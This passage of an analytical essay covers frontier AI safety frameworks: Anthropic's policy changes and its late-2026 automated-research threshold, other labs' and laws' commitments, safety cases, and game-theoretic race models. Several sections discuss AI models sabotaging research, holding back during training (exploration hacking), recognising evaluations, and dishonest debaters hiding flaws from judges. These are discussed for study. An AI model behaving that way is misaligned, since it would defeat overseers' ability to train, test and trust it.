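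Read literally, such a promise commits the developer to stop until someone solves an open problem, which could take decades. The developer might instead mean that it will write a standard later and stop until it meets that standard. It would then be judged by a standard it wrote itself, and might be tempted to make it easy to meet. Anthropic recognised this temptation and wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

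In the standard example, proceeding is acceptable when the credence that the property holds is above 0.909. If reasonable credences range from 0.8 to 0.97, the developer could either stop or proceed and sincerely claim to have kept its promise. The promise provides no way to settle a dispute over which choice was right, but it still has some force because the developer must write down a standard and defend it, and employees know when to object.

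Anthropic came close to this situation in early 2026. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level-researcher threshold. But it said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed both the threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case.

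### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic now separates the commitments it will keep regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. One hazard is that a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems could sabotage its developer's work, for example by influencing how the company trains the next model. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends, but does not guarantee this because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

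These company commitments mostly concern effort and disclosure. A developer can promise to run alignment assessments without knowing how to align a model, so the developer no longer has to either stop or break a promise when a theoretical problem remains open. But a developer can keep every such promise and still release an unsafe system.

#### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls them ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method that finds ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as everyone in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had only moderate confidence of meeting this goal by January 2027 and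 completed it in October 2026. Anthropic could judge its own success by comparing the method's findings with those from the programme. Its alignment goal is to introduce systematic measures to ensure that Claude follows its constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to act. Outsiders can check whether these measures exist more easily than whether they are enough.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the comparison with those models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues claim by claim, as a safety case does, that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations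 more often than Anthropic believes.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and its public version must omit information that matters to the overall assessment. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish anything except confidential information. An early voluntary review had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that the reviewers saw only the internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

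#### Conditions that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern highly capable models:

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
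- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their overall reduction of risk.

If even one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, neither promise applies. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

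### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people had read the early policy as a binding promise to stop. When Anthropic removed the wording, some accused it of making the commitment look firmer than it was. Williams and Freund report that the company lost trust as a result.

In Anthropic's defence, the promise always had an escape clause, so its literal wording left room for the change. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. But the clause was in a footnote, and for more than two years Anthropic let people rely on the promise as if it were firm, without correcting them.

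Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to be strong evidence for action, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

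Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but argue that Anthropic's own logic should have led it to campaign harder for regulation. In November 2026 Amodei partly met this objection by proposing a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on the speed of AI-driven AI research, and control over the pace of frontier development. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals or board approval before deploying very capable models.

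The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive to interpret ambiguous results as falling below a threshold, because crossing one would lead to a pause. Removing the pause weakens that incentive, but it also removes a warning that people would believe because pausing hurts the company. Governments and the public would have noticed if Anthropic had stopped work. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then defends going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect.

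Williams and Freund describe three options for Anthropic: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the last, although their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding any transparency. They were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

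The change matters most when nobody is sure what competitors are doing. Anthropic started from strict safeguards under version 2.2 and needed a reason to loosen them. Under version 3.4, it starts from weaker safeguards and must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Companies keep much of their safety work secret, so Anthropic will often lack that evidence and won't be required to delay.

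### A threshold met in November 2026

The first major test of the new policy came when Anthropic's own models began to speed up its research. The policy's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the normal pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

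Anthropic had trouble deciding what this threshold meant. The wording of version 3.0 could refer to either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 settled on the pace of progress. Version 3.4 clarified that AI would not meet the threshold if it greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. More data would not have answered either question, because both concerned which quantity to measure.

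Even with the definition settled, the measurement was close to the threshold. In August Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

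On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is over. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it noticed one such acceleration only afterwards.

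However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its company plan for this threshold is to research unusually strong security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, test its safeguards and publish the results. Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have called for safeguards that Anthropic had never fully defined. If they were not ready, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it used the escape clause. Version 3.4 would still require a delay if Anthropic had clear evidence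 that no competitor was close to a highly capable model. Anthropic would have struggled to find such evidence in the month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its next frontier model. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and the company had made clear in version 3.1 that it was always free to take such a step.

### What lets work continue at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

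*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, examined 12 companies' policies. It found that OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches the company's Critical level until safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI judges safeguards against misuse by whether they resist attempts to get round them, whether monitoring detects harmful use, and whether only trusted users have access to dangerous capabilities. It gives no figure for how well any of these measures must work, so the decision on Astra depended on judgement.

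Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels and recommends a security level for each, using RAND's scale. It explains how these recommendations relate to the danger, for example that a thief could use a stolen model to build more powerful ones. It is less definite about safeguards against misuse, which it says it "may include". Stelling and colleagues also find its commitment to halt development weaker than OpenAI's.

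Neither company makes continued work depend on solving a theoretical problem. OpenAI lists five things its safeguards should ensure for misaligned models. One is that the model cannot autonomously carry out tasks in ways that risk severe harm, which is a question of capability that tests can address. Stelling and colleagues describe the five as behavioural goals that lack measurable thresholds.

Google DeepMind's corresponding levels concern instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out how to pursue its own ends, including by evading human control. The company relies on monitoring at first and says it is still researching what to do about models that reach the higher level. Because it regards the levels as exploratory, it sets no criterion for how much misalignment risk is acceptable. Anthropic also allows a substitute for solving alignment in its recommendation to the industry,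 which is that developers argue either that training has not given a model dangerous goals or that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own for some other reason.

Substitutes of this kind are reasonable for weak models. A developer doesn't need a theory of alignment for a system that couldn't do serious damage if it tried, or that people can reliably monitor. But a more capable model may be able to do serious damage, and a still more capable one may be able to hide its reasoning from the monitors. Safety then depends on the model's goals, which remain an open question, and all three companies' policies are least specific on that question.

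### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues based their assessment on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Two researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and two others then checked the scores.

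Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while Cohere was last with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best existing one on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot just by adopting each other's practices.

No company scored above 50% for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. Four reached that mark, each with a gap:

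- OpenAI promised to halt development but did not cover withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic, in version 2.2, promised to pause training of more capable models but used weaker language about deployment.
- Meta promised to stop, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

The other eight scored 25% or less. Version 3.0 appeared after the assessment, and Anthropic would presumably score lower on this criterion now.

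Companies could raise many of the low scores without new theory. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past them succeed. Testers can already measure that rate. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and a company can raise its score by appointing one.

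Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6% and a top score of 30%. For these measures, the companies mostly described research they intended to do. Developers could be more open about their assumptions, as Google DeepMind was when it acknowledged that its measures depend on what a model is inclined to do. But they can't specify a tested method where none exists, and inventing a number would only hide its absence.

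The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report that its framework had led people to expect, while another company may have better practices than it publishes. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even if it is too high. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

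### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers their internal use of models as well as public releases. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. According to Anthropic, laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have started to require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

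The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. A legal duty to follow one's own framework is useful when the framework contains definite commitments, such as a test schedule or a limit on successful attacks. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a company had a "strong argument" that its model was aligned. Fines for broken promises also give companies a reason to keep them vague, especially about problems they don't know how to solve.

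## Safety cases that contain an open problem

A developer who needs a strong argument that a model is safe can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and carmakers and healthcare organisations later followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

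### The parts of a safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case whose top-level claim is that deploying a certain model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it: the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

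An **argument** is the reason the smaller claims are enough, here that every attack is either conventional or new. **Evidence**, such as test results, proofs or expert surveys, supports the claims at the bottom. An **assumption** is something the argument depends on but the developer has not established, such as that the testers got the best possible performance out of the model. A **defeater** is a reason the argument or evidence might fail. For example, attackers might later build tools that make the model more capable than it was in the tests. The developer should explain what they have done about each defeater or why it doesn't matter.

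*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four groups. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from doing so, that people can trust it even though it could cause one, or that people should defer to credible AI advisers.

Tests can largely support an argument from inability. If skilled testers with good tools cannot get a model to break into a poorly defended network, the model probably cannot break into a bank. But the argument stops holding as models improve. OpenAI could not make it about Astra's hacking ability, because Astra had produced working attacks on hardened software.

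An argument from trust concerns what a model would do with abilities it already has, including in situations that testers cannot stage, or cannot stage without the model recognising the test. To make this argument, a developer needs some theory of how training shapes behaviour.

### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the first detailed case for trusting a capable model. The case concerns a hypothetical AI agent, slightly better than people at AI research, that works inside an AI company. The agent runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The top-level claim is that the agent will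 not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

The company can't simply reward the agent for good work during training, because the work is too difficult for people to judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way around this in 2018. Two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The debaters narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it. In a dispute about a large software system, they might eventually disagree only about which version of a library the company has installed, which the judge can look up.

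Buhl and colleagues divide their top-level claim into four:

| Claim | Support they propose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | A proof that good, efficient debaters exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the agent did not hold back |
| An agent that debates this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases | A proof about the rules of debate, and tests of human judges | Evidence that arguments about real research are stable, and that judges are reliable enough |
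| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on debates about the agent's actual work | Evidence that retraining happens often enough |
| A few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Analysis of how sabotage could happen, and limits on what the agent can do | Protection against subtle sabotage spread over many runs |

Buhl and colleagues call the missing evidence for the first claim a major gap. A model might avoid trying certain good moves during training so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking. For example, it might keep a kind of sabotage available by never using a counterargument that would expose it. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee against this, but one possible check is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, the opponent probably had few unused moves.

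There is also no proof that ordinary training methods can find the best debating strategies in a realistic time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) takes up this problem and argues that learning should be central to research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge.

The fourth claim depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and successful sabotage requires at least five bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of five or more in one run is about two in a million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 24 runs and took five bad actions in the 25th would have the same average error rate. The developer therefore needs to limit the errors in each run as well as the average error rate.

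### Obfuscated arguments

The second claim faces a problem that Beth Barnes described in 2020 after experiments with debate. A dishonest debater can make an argument with a flaw that neither side can find, even if both know it is there.

A computer can quickly show that a 600-digit product of two large primes is not prime, without finding either factor. Suppose Alice dishonestly claims that such a number is prime. She splits her claim into 1,000 subclaims, each that the number has no prime factor in a certain range, and the ranges together cover every possibility up to the number's square root. Bob knows that one subclaim must be false, but to find it he would have to factor the number. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one, and even if he does, Alice can divide that range again, so she will almost certainly win. In this example the judge could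 also run the quick test, but most research questions have no such shortcut.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He gives each subclaim a probability, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong and in which direction. In a simplified version of the example, Bob gives each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't find a bad estimate. Together, Bob's estimates allow for one false subclaim, which is enough to defeat the claim that the number is prime.

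Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, using computing effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can always win if she has a stable argument made of subproblems she can solve. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have little effect on its conclusion.

The thousand-range argument is unstable, so it would fail even if the number were prime. The difference between Bob's 99.9% and the correct 100% is too small for Alice to exploit. She would need a different argument, such as a short proof. Buhl and colleagues point out that instability makes the method less useful but not unsafe, because when the agent's argument fails, the company gets no answer. But if most research questions have only unstable arguments, the agent will rarely help the company.

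The theorem also assumes that human judgement gives correct answers to simple questions. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. A safety case that cites a proof therefore has to allow for the chance that the proof is flawed.

### Progress since 2025

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found simpler rules with stronger guarantees for the same class of stable problems. Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a statement by claiming that two-thirds of them do. If the statement lacks majority support, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the papers she counts as supportive, so he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one she misdescribed. If Alice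 had claimed a bare majority of 50 papers, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

The saving grows when the debaters divide each subclaim again. With three levels of 99 subclaims, a full check would cover 970,299 bottom-level claims. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, a single debate reaches a false claim with probability 1/64. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a lie with 95% probability.

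Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every question, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues' holds on average over many questions. Under Li and colleagues' rules, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, whereas under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do better, except by a constant factor, if the only way to use human judgement is to ask questions and receive answers. Further progress therefore requires a different assumption about human judgement, and a developer has little reason to wait for better rules of this kind.

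The evidence about judges is less encouraging. Buhl and colleagues expect AI models to simulate human judges during training, because people would be too slow. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' beliefs before and after debates, so that answers they already knew did not count as successes for debate. If a simulated judge fails to learn from a debate as a person would, training will reward the wrong answers even when the debate rules are perfect.

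### Writing the open problem down

Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can make a strong safety case from their sketch with current techniques. The sketch still helps decision-makers see which doubts matter and what would reduce them.

Suppose the credence of 0.9 in the standard example is the product of three credences: 0.995 that the setting is as harmless as planned, 0.995 that the judges are reliable, and 0.909 that the model did not hold back in training. Removing all doubt about the setting and the judges would only raise the overall credence to the break-even point. Raising the third credence to 0.95 instead would make proceeding worth about 3.5. A developer who knew only the overall credence might spend a year testing judges, which could not by itself make proceeding worthwhile.

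Naming the problem can also make it easier to work on. Researchers disagree about how to define scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Buhl and colleagues instead ask a more precise question, whether the model is passing up large rewards it could have earned in training. Similarly, stability began as a condition in a theorem, but researchers can now sample real research questions and see how many have stable arguments.

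If the developer can't solve the problem, they can sometimes change the plan so that safety no longer depends on a solution. In the debate case, continued training makes up for a missing guarantee that the agent will behave as well in use as in training. This works only where a few mistakes do little harm, so the developer has to give up the more dangerous uses of the agent.

### How much confidence a case deserves

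Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in the hacking case using a method called Assurance 2.0. They took a small fragment with seven parts, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would be only 48%. Even the standard example's break-even credence of 0.909 would require about 98.6% confidence in each part.

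Separate arguments for the same claim help here, as they did with the colliders. But if they all depend on the same open assumption, and the developer is 90% confident in that assumption, they can't justify more than 90% confidence in the claim, however many there are.

To estimate probabilities for the individual parts of a safety case, Barrett, Fox and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect than those of human experts. Developers can compare an estimate for a test result with later experience, but they may have no way to check one for an unproved assumption. A panel can also reproduce the same bad guess every time. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found credible numbers hard to get, but thought trying to produce them improved the case. They also recommend that outsiders search for defeaters, because developers have blind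 spots about their own systems.

The person who makes the decision may not understand the safety case, especially if an AI system wrote it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers show that they understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why they have framed the decision that way. They would have to explain each one, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

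The proposal includes searching for simplifications that are false but may be true enough for the decision. The debate theorems contain one, since they assume that human judges are always right about simple questions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence. They designed tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone. Such tests could show that an executive has approved a model without realising that a theory is missing, but they can't supply that theory.

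### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Safety engineers start a case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Many of the AI cases are arguments for release, which developers would make after they have built the model and found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft are safe because of engineering choices throughout their development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. A case written at the end can become what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that justifies a decision someone has already made.

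This criticism applies less to the debate case, which is mainly about how to train the agent. The criticism is a good reason to write down open assumptions before training, while the developer can still choose a different design. However, aircraft engineers can design against wing failure because they know a great deal about why wings break, while an AI developer who follows the same process from the first day may still not know which training choices produce a trustworthy model.

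### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI applied the idea to the training process itself. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

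A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), describes what the documents should cover:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents look for faulty training tasks that would reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security surround the model, testers keep attacking them, and the company keeps records that nobody can alter.
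- **Monitoring.** The system should catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report on both. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a bad case, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time.

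If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should immediately begin a prepared plan to pause every affected run. This rule is clear for containment, where an assumption can fail on a particular day. It is less useful for an alignment assumption that nobody has established, because there may be no new discovery to trigger the pause. The dissenting report is the best place to object to such an assumption, and OpenAI could make the objection more effective by publishing it. The guidelines commit OpenAI to publishing the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but those investigations begin after something has gone wrong.

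### Whether safety cases should set the pace

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's objection to relying on safety cases to control the speed of AI development. Under such a system, a company must either convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy or stop development.

Westover thinks this would stop companies too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake before the edge, even if they know exactly where it is. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making one, before its developer asks to deploy it. Nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects the result to be safetywashing, in which companies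 carry on as before with official approval. The AI Futures Project would rather limit AI research directly, for example by barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

The best reply starts from Westover's own premise that nobody can make a compelling safety case for a dangerous model. If so, auditors who apply the rule honestly will refuse to approve one, and development will stop. The problem is weak auditors, and companies could also pressure the officials who enforce a six-month delay. A fixed delay is easier to enforce, but it doesn't establish whether a model is safe when the six months are over. Westover favours an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, but someone would need something very like a safety case to judge when that science was good enough.

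The more likely systems are to be unsafe, the stricter auditors must be. Suppose auditors approve every safe system and a fraction a of unsafe ones. In the standard example, the process is worth 9 − 10a, which is positive unless they approve at least 90% of unsafe systems. If the credence that a system is safe were only 0.5, the value would be 5 − 50a, and auditors would have to reject more than 90% of unsafe systems for the process to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the next models are likely to be dangerous therefore has good reason to want a simple limit, at least until auditors have a record of catching unsafe systems.

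The two methods can work together. Amodei, who proposes a waiting period, also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects that contested judgements will be unavoidable but supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

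### The demand for proof

Some researchers have asked for more than a convincing argument. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

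Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the most worrying dangers accurately enough for proofs of safety to be useful. For example, proving that an AI system will never help create a pandemic would require a reliable account of which biological changes make a germ more dangerous. Supporters answer that developers can confine a system to a narrow task and use a cautious world model that allows for every outcome experts cannot rule out. But if the model allows for too many outcomes, no useful system can be proved safe.

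Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple to develop the approach. Now that AI systems are so good at mathematics, the verifier looks like the easiest of the three parts. The world model and the specification remain difficult because, as with a definition of alignment, no proof checker can establish whether they are right.

A developer can still use such a proof as evidence in a safety case that lists the accuracy of the world model and the specification as assumptions. That may be enough for a system that controls part of a power grid, because engineers know the physics and can state which voltages are safe. For an AI agent that does open-ended research, most of the original safety question is whether those two assumptions hold.

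## Deciding when competitors may go ahead anyway

A developer that stops work after finding a gap in a safety case can't make its competitors stop too. If a competitor goes ahead with a system that depends on the same unproved property, the cautious developer gives up much of the benefit of proceeding and still faces the danger.

### Two developers and one open question

Suppose two developers face the decision in the standard example, and one open property determines whether both their systems are safe. If it holds, a developer who proceeds alone gains 10. If both proceed, they share the customers and gain 7 each. One who stops while the other proceeds still gains 4, because it benefits from the medicines and tools that the other's system makes possible. If the property fails and either developer proceeds, both lose 100. With a credence of 0.9, one developer's expected payoffs are:

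| | Rival stops | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 100 = −6.4 |
| Developer proceeds | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 | 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 100 = −3.7 |

Each developer does best to stop if the other stops and to proceed if the other proceeds. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both stop and one where both proceed, because in either case neither developer can do better by changing course alone. Both would prefer to stop together, but each has to trust the other to stop.

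If the rival proceeds with probability q, stopping is worth −6.4q, while proceeding is worth −1 × (1 − q) − 3.7q, or −1 − 2.7q. Stopping is better only when 3.7q is less than 1, which means q is below about 0.27. A developer who thinks there is a one in three chance that the rival will proceed should therefore proceed too, although a sole developer with the same doubts about safety would stop.

If both developers have stronger doubts, they need less trust in each other. At a credence of 0.8, proceeding alone is worth −12, and stopping is better unless the rival proceeds with probability above 0.83.

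When the rival is certain to proceed, however, the developer does better by proceeding too, as long as it thinks the property has any chance of holding. If the property fails, the developer loses 100 either way. If the property holds, the developer gains 7 by proceeding and 4 by stopping.

This also changes the value of research. A clairvoyant's answer about the property was worth 9 to a sole developer, but it is worth nothing to a developer whose rival will proceed regardless, because no answer would change that developer's choice. If both developers hear the answer and act on it, however, each can expect 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 instead of −3.7. A developer who finds a refutation therefore has a strong reason to publish it.

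### When the risk differs between developers

A careful company may have a better reason to take part when the danger is a failure rate that each company can measure and reduce. Suppose a careless company's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful company's has a 2% chance, and society uses only the system that is ready first. The risk is 10% if the careful company stays out, and 6% if it joins and has a 50% chance of finishing first.

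The benefit disappears if competition makes the careless company cut enough corners to raise its risk to 18%. It also disappears if society uses both systems. If they fail independently, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8%, compared with 10% from the careless company's system alone. The careful company therefore reduces the risk only if it replaces its rival's system or at least makes that system safer.

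Amodei's argument that developers' choices determine much of the risk depends on companies differing in, for example, how carefully they train their models and whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. In September Amodei wrote that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic aimed for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

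That reasoning fails if the danger comes from one unsolved problem that both companies share. The risk is then 10% whichever company finishes first. Taking part reduces the risk only if it helps to solve the problem, for example by giving safety researchers a frontier model to study. If those researchers had a 30% chance of finding a remedy in time, and the rival would adopt it, the risk would fall to 7%. But joining the race might also leave less time to find a remedy.

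Most real cases combine both kinds of risk. A company may be much better than its rivals at finding known faults and still depend on the same untested assumption about how training shapes a model's goals. Its record on known faults is a reason to take part, but it is little evidence that the shared assumption is true.

### How a race affects caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure on competing AI teams to neglect safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

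If the teams know each other's skill, a leader who is ahead by Δ chooses

s = Δ/e,

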